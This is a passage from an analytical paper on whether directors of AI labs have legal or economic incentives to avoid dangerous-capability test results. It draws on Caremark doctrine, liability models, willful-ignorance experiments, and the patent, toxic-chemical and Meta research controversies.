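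Even Sarch's version requires some suspicion. Other theorists would drop that requirement, and Sarch agrees that people can be morally at fault without any suspicion. His example is a host who dislikes a guest with a seafood allergy, and so never thinks to check the salad dressing. Sarch classes this as negligence in law, and he doubts that negligence could ever be bad enough to count as knowledge.

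Delaware law deals better with early avoidance, because an information-systems claim doesn't require the directors to have suspected anything. If the young lab's board had set up no reporting at all, it would be in the same position as the board that never thinks to ask. But the yearly statement is a reporting system, though a thin one, so a stockholder would need proof that the directors chose it to stay ignorant. The best argument for liability is Rhee's idea of bad faith as a rule against evasion, but it still requires the directors to have known they were evading a duty. At a lab with weak models, they probably had a good reason not to read every test result.

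The arrangement becomes harder to defend as the models improve. Directors read the news, see competitors add safeguards, and may receive employee reports under California's law. If they then renew the arrangement without discussing it, a judge may ask why. A director who wanted to stay safely ignorant would have to avoid both the test result and the evidence that a test was needed.

### When nobody knows enough

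Sometimes the important facts are spread among a company's employees, and no one person knows them all. A biologist at a lab might know that the model gives novices substantial help, while a security engineer knows that a user can bypass the filters in an afternoon, and a sales manager knows that a large customer is about to offer the model to millions of people. None of them knows that the lab is about to make a dangerous release, and the directors haven't heard any of these facts.

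Sarch argues that the law should sometimes treat the company as having this knowledge, because an employee who culpably keeps colleagues ignorant can be as blameworthy as one who preserves his own ignorance. His argument would apply if the head of evaluations had forbidden the biologist and the engineer to compare notes, but not if they worked in different buildings and had never thought to.

When a court attributes knowledge to a company, that does not establish what its directors knew. A stockholder bringing a red-flags claim cannot show that warnings reached the board by combining what a biologist, an engineer and a sales manager each knew.

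An information-systems claim fits this problem better, because a reporting system exists largely to bring scattered facts together. But the system need not catch everything, so if the lab's biology and security teams each reported regularly to the same committee and nobody noticed that their findings were dangerous in combination, the directors would probably not be liable.

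## When does a board gain by not looking?

A board gains by not looking when its directors would lose more from a bad test result than they risk by staying ignorant. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1980s, mostly for companies that sell risky products or employ people who break the law. They reach different conclusions because they assume different things about what happens to someone who doesn't look.

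### What is a test worth?

Suppose a company's product has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous product has a 30% chance of causing harm worth 100, and safeguards that cost 10 would cut that chance to 3%. A test would reveal for certain whether the product is dangerous. (The numbers are invented and could stand for any unit of money.)

Without the test, the safeguards aren't worth buying, because they cost 10 and the average harm without them is only 6 (20% of 30% of 100). With the test, the company can skip the safeguards unless the product turns out to be dangerous, so the average cost of safeguards and remaining harm is 20% of 13, or 2.6. The test therefore saves society 3.4 on average, and is worth running if it costs less than that.

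Whether the company itself saves money by not looking depends on the law. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have, and courts can judge the care required in different ways.

| Liability rule | Company's average cost if it stays ignorant | Average cost if it tests, not counting the test | Value of the test to the company |
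|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Negligence, judged by how dangerous the product really was | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Negligence, judged by what the company knew | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A strictly liable company pays for all the harm it causes, so it values the test exactly as much as society does. Under the second rule it values the test slightly more, because once it has safeguards it no longer pays for the harm that remains. Under the third rule, an ignorant company pays nothing because it counts as having acted reasonably given what it knew. Testing would only oblige it to buy safeguards, so it would refuse even a free test.

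Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, summarize the research behind the first two rules. They report that Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that strict liability leads people to gather the right amount of information. Under negligence, the result depends on details such as whether courts consider only the care someone took or also the decision to become informed. In another 1992 paper, Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that negligence gives people too much reason to learn about risks, as in the second row. Both 1992 papers assume that people have no insurance and care only about their average costs.

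Bajtelsmit and Thistle then allow for people who dislike risk and can buy fairly priced insurance. A company that hasn't tested its product pays an average premium, while one that has pays a low premium if the product is safe and a high one if it isn't. Testing is therefore a gamble on the price of insurance. If this risk outweighs the benefit of choosing the right safeguards, a company may refuse free information even under strict liability. In earlier work on negligence, they had found that information kept its value if insurers couldn't tell who had it.

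The red-flags claim resembles the third rule, because it depends on what directors knew. The information-systems claim makes some ignorance costly too.

### When looking makes it easier to get caught

Strict liability encourages testing in this example because the harm comes to light whether or not the company has tested. Crimes by employees often stay hidden unless the employer looks for them. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, found in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that strict liability can discourage a company from detecting its employees' crimes.

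Suppose a company's employees commit ten crimes a year, the government discovers 10% of them on its own, and the company pays a fine of 100 for each crime discovered. Its fines average 100 a year. A monitoring program would reduce the number of crimes to six, but it would also create records and witnesses, so the government would discover 30% of the remaining crimes. The company's fines would then average 180 a year. It would prevent four crimes a year but pay 80 more in fines, plus the cost of the program.

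These figures are also invented, and monitoring could pay for itself if it prevented more crimes or exposed fewer. Arlen's argument holds only if the company can detect wrongdoing more easily than the government can, and there is a real chance that what it finds will reach the authorities. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compared strict liability with rules that reduce a company's liability if it has a compliance program or reports wrongdoing. Some American states had gone further and made companies' environmental audits privileged, which limits their use as evidence.

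An AI lab's board could face either situation. A biological attack would become public whatever the board did, and investigators would try to find out whether the attacker had used an AI model. That is closer to Shavell's case. But if a lab quietly released a model with weaker safeguards than its frontier safety framework required, outsiders might never know unless someone inside the company had checked. A board that thought only about liability would therefore have more reason to avoid learning that the company had broken its own rules than to avoid learning that a model was dangerous.

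### Results that cannot stay private

Laws that force companies to publish what they know can also discourage testing. The reason is clearest when tests are free, as *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) assumes. If sellers may keep their results private, buyers will assume that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so sellers will test in order to show good ones. If the law requires sellers to publish every result, silence means only that the seller has not tested, so a seller can skip the test without looking suspicious.

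Tests usually cost money, and buyers often can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has tested its product. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a market with both features. In a simplified version, half of all products are safe and the other half cause their buyers an expected harm of 40. Each seller earns 100 minus the harm buyers expect from its product.

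Suppose first that the law requires sellers to disclose their test results. Buyers expect an untested product to cause 20 in harm, so its seller earns 80. A seller that tests earns 100 after a good result and 60 after a bad one, for an average of 80, so it gains nothing by testing.

Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of the sellers test. Sellers with bad results keep quiet, and buyers can't distinguish them from sellers that never tested. Buyers expect a silent seller's product to do about 27 in harm, so the seller earns about 73. A seller that tests earns 100 if the result is good and about 73 if it is bad, for an average of about 87. The test has become worth about 13, because the seller can disclose a good result and hide a bad one.

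In the full model, companies also adjust their prices after a test, so testing has some value even when disclosure is compulsory. But testing is always worth more when disclosure is voluntary, and more companies test. Polinsky and Shavell show that society can be better off under either system, because voluntary disclosure encourages companies to collect more information but lets them withhold some of it from buyers.

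In this model, the effect of compulsory disclosure also depends on the liability rule. If companies are strictly liable to their customers, buyers expect compensation for any harm and don't care about the risk, so compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Under negligence, companies avoid liability by taking the required care, and compulsory disclosure again reduces testing. This result assumes that companies choose their level of care before they learn how dangerous the product is. A lab that could add filters after a worrying test would not fit that assumption.

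More testing isn't always better. Shavell's earlier model in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) found that voluntary disclosure leads people to collect too much information, and that society does better if sellers must disclose what they know. For example, a company might waste money learning something slightly before everyone would have learned it anyway. This seems a small concern for tests for weapons-related capabilities, because their results can change which safeguards a lab installs.

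These models fit a lab imperfectly because they assume that a product's victims are its customers. A customer who uses an AI model to write software may not care much that it could help a stranger make a pathogen. Publishing that finding might therefore hardly affect sales, but it could still attract regulators and plaintiffs. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but it also requires them to run the tests their frameworks promise. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much testing companies do, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so.

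After Blue Bell, directors also have to assume that a future plaintiff may read any board papers management sends them. This makes directors less inclined to ask for results they couldn't later hide.

### A duty to act, but no duty to look

Arlen (2023), in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, applies this kind of reasoning to directors. She points out that because directors must stop any lawbreaking they know about, they have a reason not to learn about it. They can set up pay and promotion policies that reward employees for making money by any means, and a compliance program that doesn't report to the board how they made it.

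Arlen warns in a footnote that requiring management to tell the board about any misconduct the company detects could backfire. If directors are liable for failing to stop the misconduct they are told about, they may prefer that the company not try to detect it. She therefore thinks directors also need a basic duty to make a good-faith effort to have the company look for misconduct.

Arlen argues that the 1996 *Caremark* decision didn't do more because Chancellor Allen misjudged why directors neglect oversight. He thought the main reasons were inertia and the fear of offending management by setting up controls that other companies did without. If the law required every board to have a reporting system, no chief executive could take it as an insult. So he let directors decide what the system would report to them. In her view, he overlooked how profitable corporate crime can be. Many directors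 used their freedom to choose to review policies and training while hearing little about actual violations.

The warning applies to a lab with a standing instruction to send the board any test result above a threshold. If nothing requires the lab to test thoroughly, the instruction also gives directors and managers a reason to approve fewer or easier tests.

But Arlen's argument is about breaking the law, so the incentive she describes is strongest when a result would also show that the release violates a statute or the company's framework.

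### A simple model of the board's choice

A director deciding whether to ask for a test can compare the average cost of two options. One is to stay ignorant. The other is to look, and to add safeguards if the model turns out to be dangerous. Seven quantities of the director's problem are fixed in advance, and the numbers here are illustrative, not estimates:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
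| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 0.2 |
| h | Chance that a dangerous model causes harm if the board does nothing | 0.3 |
| h′ | The same chance after safeguards | 0.03 |
| c | Cost of testing | 1 |
| m | Cost of safeguards | 10 |
| L | Director's loss if a court finds liability | 100 |
| r | Chance of liability after harm, if the director looked and responded in good faith | 0.05 |

The eighth quantity, q, is the chance that a court holds the director liable for ignorance if harm occurs. The question is how large q must be before the director is better off looking.

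Only losses to the director count here, and they need not be financial. The company pays for the test and the safeguards, but a director might lose time, the chief executive's goodwill or some of the value of their company stock.

An ignorant director pays L only if the model is dangerous, it causes harm and a court punishes the ignorance. The average cost is phqL. A director who looks always bears the cost of the test, c. If the model is dangerous, the director also bears the cost of safeguards, m, and a small remaining risk of liability, h′rL. The average cost of looking is therefore c + p(m + h′rL). Looking is cheaper when:

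**q > [c + p(m + h′rL)] / (phL)**

With the values in the table, staying ignorant costs 6q, where q is the probability that courts punish ignorance after a disaster, and looking costs 3.03. A director who thinks only about these costs will look if q is above 3.03/6, or about 0.51, and will otherwise prefer not to know.

Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change from the starting values | Threshold for q |
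|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Courts punish half of good-faith responses that fail (r = 0.5) | 0.55 |
| The director's loss is ten times larger (L = 1,000) | 0.06 |
| The test is free (c = 0) | 0.34 |
| Safeguards cost twice as much (m = 20) | 0.84 |
| The model is very unlikely to be dangerous (p = 0.02) | 2.0 |

Even if the test were free, the threshold would still be about a third. The director avoids the test mainly because of the cost of acting on the result, so making safeguards cheaper would help more than making evaluations cheaper.

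A threshold above 1 means even certain punishment would not persuade the director to look. This happens when the danger seems very unlikely, because the director must pay for a test that will almost always find nothing. A board could therefore sincerely believe that a test is a waste of time, even though a rare disaster might kill thousands of people. The director's loss, L, grows with the number of deaths only if the company's losses and the court's award do too.

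The result depends heavily on L. With the other starting values unchanged, the threshold exceeds 1 when L is below about 50, so fear of liability would never make a director look if they expected to lose less than that. Directors may stand to lose far less than the headline size of a company's settlement, but the actual amount is an empirical question.

Punishing good-faith responses has little effect in this example because the safeguards cut the chance of harm by nine-tenths, which means a director who responds rarely ends up in court. If the safeguards only halved the chance of harm, raising r from 0.05 to 0.5 would move the threshold from about 0.53 to 0.75. Protection for directors who respond in good faith is therefore most useful when no safeguard works very well, as may usually be the case with a new kind of danger.

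The model also assumes that a director who learns of the danger will respond. With the starting values, a self-interested director would respond only if the chance of being held liable in court for knowingly doing nothing were above about 0.34. Below that, the director would ignore the result even after paying for the test.

This complicates the case for strict red-flags claims, which make directors respond to what they know but don't make ignorance any riskier. Suppose a director who knew and did nothing had a 90% chance of being punished, and an ignorant one had a 20% chance. Ignorance would cost 1.2 on average, while looking would still cost 3.03, or 2.03 if the test were free. If both chances were 90%, ignorance would cost 5.4 and the director would look. A free test can make this director worse off only when the law treats ignorance more leniently than knowledge.

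### Stock, rivals and conscience

Directors often receive part of their pay in company stock. Arlen argues that this encourages them to tolerate profitable misconduct, since they share in the profits and the company will probably not get caught. At a lab, stock would make a delayed release more expensive for the directors, which raises m.

But stock also falls after a disaster, whether or not the directors are liable. If harm would cost the director 50 in stock value on top of any liability, the threshold drops from 0.51 to about 0.06. If owning stock also doubled the director's cost of safeguards to 20, the threshold would be about 0.39. The net effect depends on whether directors expect investors to punish a disaster more than a delay, and on whether the directors will still own the stock when a disaster happens.

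Directors' concern for other people works the same way as the fall in stock value. A director who would mind causing a mass killing as much as losing 50 has the same threshold of 0.06. If the figure is above about 56, the director will look even if courts never punish ignorance. Most directors presumably care at least a little about such a disaster, so fewer would probably choose ignorance than the model predicts. However, directors might persuade themselves that the danger is remote, which lowers p and makes looking seem pointless.

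Competition raises the cost of both testing and safeguards, because both take time, during which a rival might win customers. If time pressure tripled the cost of testing, the threshold would rise to 0.84, as it would if the cost of safeguards doubled. A director may also feel less obliged to be cautious if another lab is about to release an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, since caution would then seem to prevent little harm. But this doesn't reduce the director's legal risk, which depends on what their own lab's model does.

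The model also treats the board as one person, but a single worried director can ask for a test and make the other directors' ignorance harder to defend. That director may, however, bear most of the social penalty for asking, while all the directors share any protection the test provides.

### Tests designed to find little

The model's most important omission may be that a board can choose a bad test. So far, the test has caught every dangerous AI model. Suppose the board can instead buy, for the same price, a test that catches only one in five. If the test misses the danger and harm follows, the directors can show a court that they had the AI model tested and relied on an evaluator's reassuring report. Assume that courts hold directors liable in only 5% of such cases.

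| Board's choice | Average cost to the director | Chance that the model causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 6q | 6% |
| Weak test | 1.65 | 4.9% |
| Thorough test | 3.03 | 0.6% |

The director loses less with the weak test than with the thorough one for every value of q, and less than with ignorance once q exceeds about 0.27. If courts punished ignorance more often, this board would therefore start testing, but it would choose the weak test, which would make the public only slightly safer.

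Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer undemanding tests. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) study sellers who choose both the test and what to disclose about it. They find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that a planner acting for society could improve the outcome by raising the passing standard. These sellers want a better price and aren't worried about liability, but a lab's board might like pass/fail results for both reasons, because a pass reassures customers without telling the directors how close the model came to failing.

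Regulators can prescribe the test themselves, but they have to decide in advance what to cover. Polinsky and Shavell mention American rules that require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. A required biology test with only textbook questions would leave a similar gap.

A court could make the thorough test more attractive by looking closely at how the board chose its evaluator and what it asked the evaluator to do. With these numbers, the weak test stops being the cheaper choice once the chance of liability after a missed danger rises from 5% to about 34%. It would be difficult for courts to raise the chance that far without also punishing boards that chose a good test and were unlucky, because a judge would see a clean report followed by a disaster whether the test was weak or thorough.

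## Do people and companies avoid knowledge that could make them liable?

In experiments, about 40% of people turn down free information about whether their choice will hurt someone else. Companies probably avoid unwelcome knowledge too, but the evidence is weaker. It consists largely of lawyers' accounts, gaps in safety data and disputed allegations.

### Six dollars or five

The standard experiment, from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007), adapted the dictator game, in which one player (the "dictator") decides how much money both players receive. Option A paid the dictator $6 and option B paid $5. In the basic version, the other player got $1 under A and $5 under B, so the dictator's extra dollar cost the other player $4. Nineteen dictators saw all these amounts, and only 26% of them chose A.

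Another 32 dictators saw only their own payments. The other player's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case A was better for both players. The dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. Among the dictators whose interests did conflict with the other player's, 63% took the $6.

Those groups were very small, but the result has held up. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combines 14 published studies that used this game and finds that 45% of 3,332 participants stayed ignorant, with rates ranging from 16% to 73% between studies. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variations of the experiment, finds that 40% of people avoided easily available information. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* reports that 55%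 of people made the generous choice when they knew the consequences, but only 39% did when they could avoid knowing.

The people in these experiments had no legal reason to stay ignorant. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a replication by Larson and Capra (2009), people avoided the information even when the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Their ignorance was useful mainly as an excuse to themselves. A director might therefore avoid a worrying test result even if no stockholder could ever sue, and changing liability rules would not remove that motive.

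### Who has to ask?

Small changes to the experiment can eliminate most of the ignorance. In a 2014 experiment that Grossman and Hua discuss, Grossman found that 45% of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to see the other player's payments. The share fell to 25% when they had to click either way, and to 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant.

Ignorance is usually the default for a board, because directors see what management sends them and have to ask for anything more. Under a standing instruction to send test results to the board, a director who didn't want to see a result would have to say so, probably in front of colleagues. Grossman's experiment suggests that few would, but it can't show whether directors would agree to such an instruction in the first place, because the dictators in the experiment had no say in which option was the default.

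Some of the ignorance in these experiments is accidental. Grossman and Hua think inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable portion of it. Another experiment, with 4,626 participants, compared the usual game with a nearly identical one in which people had no self-image to protect. Concern for self-image led people to avoid information, but less than half as much as the usual interpretation of the game implies.

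Under Delaware law, directors who avoid a result so they can plead ignorance may be acting in bad faith, while inattentive directors are only careless. The 40% figure therefore does not mean that four in ten directors would deliberately avoid a test.

Costs affect whether people avoid information, roughly as economic models of the board's choice predict. According to Grossman and Hua, people avoid information less when it is cheap to get and when being fair costs them little. They avoid it more under time pressure, which labs often face before a release. In *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*, Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019) either offered people a small sum to stay ignorant or charged them a small sum to do so. Some people were willing to pay, but demand for ignorance changed by about 50% between a small charge and a small reward, so the preference was weak for many people.

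That is encouraging if looking takes a director only a few hours of reading, but less so if a bad result would delay a product worth billions of dollars, since no laboratory experiment involves stakes that high.

Evidence on meat eating suggests that some people avoid information because it would change what they do. *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, which combines a laboratory experiment with data from university canteens, found that ignorance about farming practices led people to eat more meat from intensive farms. People who preferred to avoid information about these practices responded particularly strongly when they saw it, but the effect disappeared within two weeks. If directors are similar, those least willing to see a test result may be the most influenced by it, and one alarming briefing a year may not affect their decisions for long.

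### Does ignorance reduce punishment?

Directors care about what happens after a disaster, so the most relevant experiment is one that includes punishment. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2014), dictators decided whether to learn how their choice would affect the other player. A third person, who saw the dictator's decision and the resulting payments, could then punish the dictator.

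The answer depended on how things turned out:

| The dictator's choice | After an unfair outcome | After a fair outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the consequences, then chose | Punished more | Punished less |
| Chose without learning the consequences | Punished less | Punished more |

Ignorance therefore partly protected dictators from punishment when the other player did badly. But observers also punished dictators for staying ignorant, even when the other player wasn't harmed.

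Bartling and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people care about both the fairness of the result and the fairness of the chances. In the 2007 game, for example, dictators who know that interests conflict and still take the $6 leave the other player with $1 for certain. Dictators who take the $6 without looking give the other player an even chance of $1 or $5, which is $3 on average. If the result is $1, the outcome is equally unfair in both cases, but the ignorant dictator gave the other player better odds. If the result is $5, the ignorant dictator still risked leaving the other player with $1, whereas an informed one knew the choice was harmless.

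There is therefore some reason to judge directors less harshly after a bad outcome if they did not know of the danger. In the invented example of the board's choice, releasing an untested model carries a 6% chance of harm, while releasing one that the directors know to be dangerous carries a 30% chance, so directors who knew accepted a much larger risk. But the untested model may be the same dangerous model, and the directors could have found that out by testing it.

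Courts are also likely to make ignorance more attractive than it was in this experiment, where observers punished ignorance even when it led to no harm. If a board skips a test and no harm follows, stockholders usually have no loss to sue over.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose observers deduct 5 points from a dictator who knowingly causes an unfair outcome and 3 from one who causes it in ignorance. When the outcome is fair, they deduct 1 point from an ignorant dictator and none from an informed one. The dictator intends to take the larger payment regardless, and doing so causes an unfair outcome in half of all cases.

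| Who gets punished | Average loss if informed | Average loss if ignorant | Advantage of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictators with fair or unfair outcomes | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Only dictators with unfair outcomes | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Punishing only bad outcomes doubles the advantage of ignorance, but not for a dictator who would act on the information. When interests conflict, that dictator could choose the fair option, giving up a little money but escaping punishment altogether. Ignorance as a shield therefore mainly attracts people who expect to ignore what they would learn, or who would find it very expensive to respond.

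The experiment doesn't show that people will take advantage of the leniency. *Ignorance, intention and stochastic outcomes* (Friedrichsen, Momsen and Piasenti, 2022) lists it among the studies in which people behaved much the same whether or not the information was hidden. In the paper's own experiment, which resembles a workplace, one player made an investment that might fail through bad luck, and a second player then decided how generously to share some money with the first. Many of the second players chose not to look up how much the first had invested, but they were not clearly using ignorance as an excuse to share less. The sample was only big enough to rule out a large effect.

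### A chief executive who doesn't read the study

Another set of experiments about company bosses comes closer to a lab's situation. Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues (2023), in *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing*, asked 201 people to read stories about a chief executive deciding whether to launch a profitable product. In one story, the product was a fertilizer that might kill bees, birds and rodents. A new study had found that it did, and the stories varied in how the chief executive came to know or not know this. In every version, the chief executive launched the product and the harm followed.

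Participants rated the chief executive's responsibility from 0 to 10. They also rated how likely the chief executive had thought the harm was. The researchers' estimates imply these averages:

| What happened before the launch | Responsibility | Perceived belief in the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A report failed to mention the study | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| The report mentioned the study, and the chief executive chose not to look into it | 7.9 | 4.0 |
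| The report gave the study's findings | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| The chief executive looked into the study and learned the findings | 9.4 | 8.8 |

Refusing to look reduced the chief executive's blame only about half as much as innocent ignorance did, partly because participants suspected that the executive had guessed the answer.

In a second experiment, designed to remove that suspicion, some of the 395 participants read that the ignorant chief executive saw a 20% chance of harm, and others read 50%. Refusing to look still increased blame, but by about 0.9 points instead of 1.7. Participants also thought a chief executive who refused to look was more likely to have launched the product anyway. In a third experiment, telling participants whether knowledge would have changed the decision reduced the difference in blame further.

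The responsibility people assigned did not clearly differ between a suspicion of 20% and one of 50%. Ordinary people therefore seem willing to blame someone for avoiding the truth even when that person's suspicion is much weaker than the belief in a high probability that *Global-Tech* requires.

Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, find across several studies that people blame the willfully ignorant less than those who knew, but more than those who were ignorant by accident. People also assign less blame if the information was expensive to get, or if the ignorant person had shown a desire to know. This last tendency could help a board that orders a weak test, because observers may see an effort to learn without noticing that the test was unlikely to find anything.

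These ratings are a better guide to public anger, or perhaps to how a jury would decide an injury suit, than to the outcome of a Caremark claim, which the Court of Chancery hears without a jury. Its judges may share the intuition that knowing is worse, but in an information-systems claim they can also hold directors liable for the ignorance itself.

### Nine people and their lawyers

The dictator in these experiments decides alone, while a board decides as a group. If each of nine directors independently had a 60% chance of asking for a result, the chance that nobody asked would be less than one in 3,000. But directors' decisions are not independent, because they take cues from the chair and the chief executive, and each may assume that somebody else has asked.

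Koh, at the University of Mannheim, compared people deciding alone with people deciding in groups of three, when the choice could harm an outsider. Individuals sought information about the harm equally often in both settings. This is mild evidence against the idea that groups make their members less curious, but the participants were strangers in a laboratory who, unlike directors, had no careers or friendships to protect.

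Most people don't work out for themselves how ignorance will affect their punishment, but directors have lawyers who can explain it, so directors may respond to it more. In one experiment, a "dictator" decided how to split money with another player, and the people who could punish the dictator could avoid learning how unfair the split was. They punished less as a result, but dictators became more selfish only when the experimenters told them about this.

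Lawyers' advice could lead boards either to seek knowledge or to avoid it. Since the Blue Bell ruling, a competent lawyer will tell a board to monitor its central risks, but may also warn directors to be careful about what they ask for in writing.

### Engineers who don't read patents

Patent law is the best-known example of lawyers advising companies to avoid knowledge. A company that infringes a patent it has never heard of must still pay ordinary damages. But federal law lets a judge award up to three times that amount, and in *Halo v. Pulse* (2016) the Supreme Court said such awards generally depend on what the infringer knew at the time. If ordinary damages are $10 million, evidence that an engineer had read the patent could help raise the bill to $30 million.

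Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, and Ragesh Tangri, a practicing lawyer, criticized the effects of this rule in *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (2003). They reported that lawyers regularly advised clients not to read other people's patents. The Federal Trade Commission heard similar testimony for its 2003 report on innovation. Such advice defeats one purpose of patents, which is to make inventions public so that others can learn from them.

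The accounts are credible because they come from people who gave or received the advice, but they are less useful for judging how much difference the advice made. In *Ignoring Patents* (2008), Lemley described other reasons for companies to take little notice of patents, such as the number of patents in industries like computing. Engineers might not read patents even if no lawyer objected.

Surveys of researchers give some reason for caution about attributing ignorance of patents to fear of liability. Walsh, Cho and Cohen reported in *Science* in 2005 that only about 5% of academic biomedical researchers regularly checked for patents relevant to their work. Few of them had reason to fear triple damages, so most of this ignorance probably had other causes. Lisa Ouellette's 2012 survey of nanotechnology researchers, however, found that most had read patents. Neither survey isolates the effect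 of legal advice inside companies.

A better test would compare engineers' habits before and after changes in the law. In 2007 the federal appeals court for patent cases made willful infringement much harder to prove, and in 2016 *Halo* made it easier again. If fear of liability kept engineers from reading patents, they should have read more of them between 2007 and 2016.

Directors probably have less incentive to avoid knowledge than the patent example suggests. A company has no general duty to search for patents before it sells a product, so not reading them carries little legal risk of its own. Directors were in a similar position before *Caremark*. But the example shows that legal departments sometimes discourage employees from learning things that could increase the company's liability, even at companies that employ many researchers.

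### Chemicals nobody tested

A company that learns nothing about the toxicity of its products may also prevent victims from proving their case, as law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who sue over a chemical generally have to show that it can cause their kind of illness and that it caused theirs. Cancer may appear decades after exposure and usually has other possible causes. Without research on the chemical, victims will probably lose, and the manufacturer is the obvious party to do that research.

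On this argument, a manufacturer gains little legally from a reassuring study, because it was unlikely to lose in court anyway, but an alarming study could give plaintiffs the evidence they need. Wagner concluded that the law rewards manufacturers for not investigating long-term harm, and she proposed making it easier for victims to prove causation when a manufacturer hasn't done basic testing.

The available data fit Wagner's account, but they can't show how often companies stayed ignorant for legal reasons. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency looked at nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made in or imported into the United States in large quantities. It found no public results from basic toxicity tests for 43% of them, and a full set for only 7%. Companies may have had results they didn't publish, and even a company with no fear of lawsuits might skip a test that costs money and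 that nobody required.

Wagner's argument applies only partly to an AI lab. A biological attack would be obvious without decades of medical research, and records of the attacker's conversations with a model might show what help it gave. Outside researchers can also test a model once it is on sale, although they may lack access to the version without safeguards.

Causation could still be hard to prove, because the lab would say that the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. A controlled trial comparing novices with and without the model is designed to test that claim. If the lab has never run one, both it and its opponents have less evidence to use in court.

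### Meta's researchers

Meta studied the harm its products might cause, and has recently been accused of then learning to be careful about what it found. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The company's critics used the research as evidence.

In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on children's safety in virtual reality. The employees alleged that after Haugen's leak, company lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive research. According to the documents, researchers were told they could involve lawyers to make their communications legally privileged, and could describe findings more vaguely. Two former researchers repeated the main accusations at a Senate hearing that month.

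Meta denied suppressing research. It said the employees had combined a few examples to support a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety.

In a separate case, brought by the District of Columbia over harm to young users, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled in October 2025 that Meta could not use lawyer-client privilege to withhold certain documents. She found reason to believe that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings to reduce the company's liability, and she relied on an exception for legal advice that helps a client commit a crime or fraud. The ruling did not find Meta liable for harming anyone. Meta called the discussions routine and appropriate, and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings.

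The following month, Reuters described court filings by American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. The districts alleged that in a 2020 Meta study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then ended the research instead of publishing the findings or studying the question further. Meta said it stopped because the study's methods were flawed.

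If the employees' account is right, it is the most direct example here of lawyers limiting safety research because of liability. It also suggests that companies can keep a research program but put less of its work in writing, which would leave managers with some knowledge and outsiders with little evidence. An AI lab could do the same by telling its board the results of tests for weapons capabilities only in conversation.

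The 180 studies don't disprove the accusations, because a company can approve many studies and still block the few that matter most. But the accusations come largely from former employees and from parties suing Meta, who have reason to select the worst examples. They also concern managers and lawyers, who were presumably worried mainly about suits by users and governments, so they provide little evidence about whether directors stayed ignorant to avoid a Caremark claim.

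### Did boards change after Blue Bell?

The most useful evidence would come from boards themselves. If the information-systems claim works, boards should have monitored central risks more closely after the Blue Bell ruling in June 2019, and their companies should have broken fewer laws. No established body of research shows whether either happened.

Law firms told their clients about the ruling, and Boeing's board later set up a safety committee. But Boeing was responding to two crashes and its own stockholder suit, so its conduct can't show how boards with no recent disaster reacted.

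A researcher could count new safety committees, since public companies disclose their main board committees, but finding out what the committees do would be much harder. Board minutes are normally private. Outsiders see them mainly when a stockholder has inspected the company's records, often after something has gone wrong, so the available minutes come from an unrepresentative sample of companies. Longer minutes could also mean only that boards were recording more of their discussions on their lawyers' advice.

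Violations are also hard to interpret. A company that looks harder for wrongdoing may find and report more of it, so a successful compliance program could appear to make things worse. The pandemic began less than a year after the ruling and disrupted inspections, workplaces and supply chains, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 2019 is unreliable.

Comparing Delaware with a more lenient state has a different problem, because companies choose where to incorporate. In *What Happens in Nevada?* (2014), Barzuza and Smith found that companies incorporated in Nevada, which protects directors and officers more than Delaware does, were 30–40% more likely to publish financial results that they later had to correct. They thought Nevada's law attracted companies prone to such failures. The difference therefore doesn't show that stricter liability would have made the same companies more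 careful. Financial reporting also differs greatly from testing a model for weapons capabilities.

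## How large is the threat to an AI lab director in practice?

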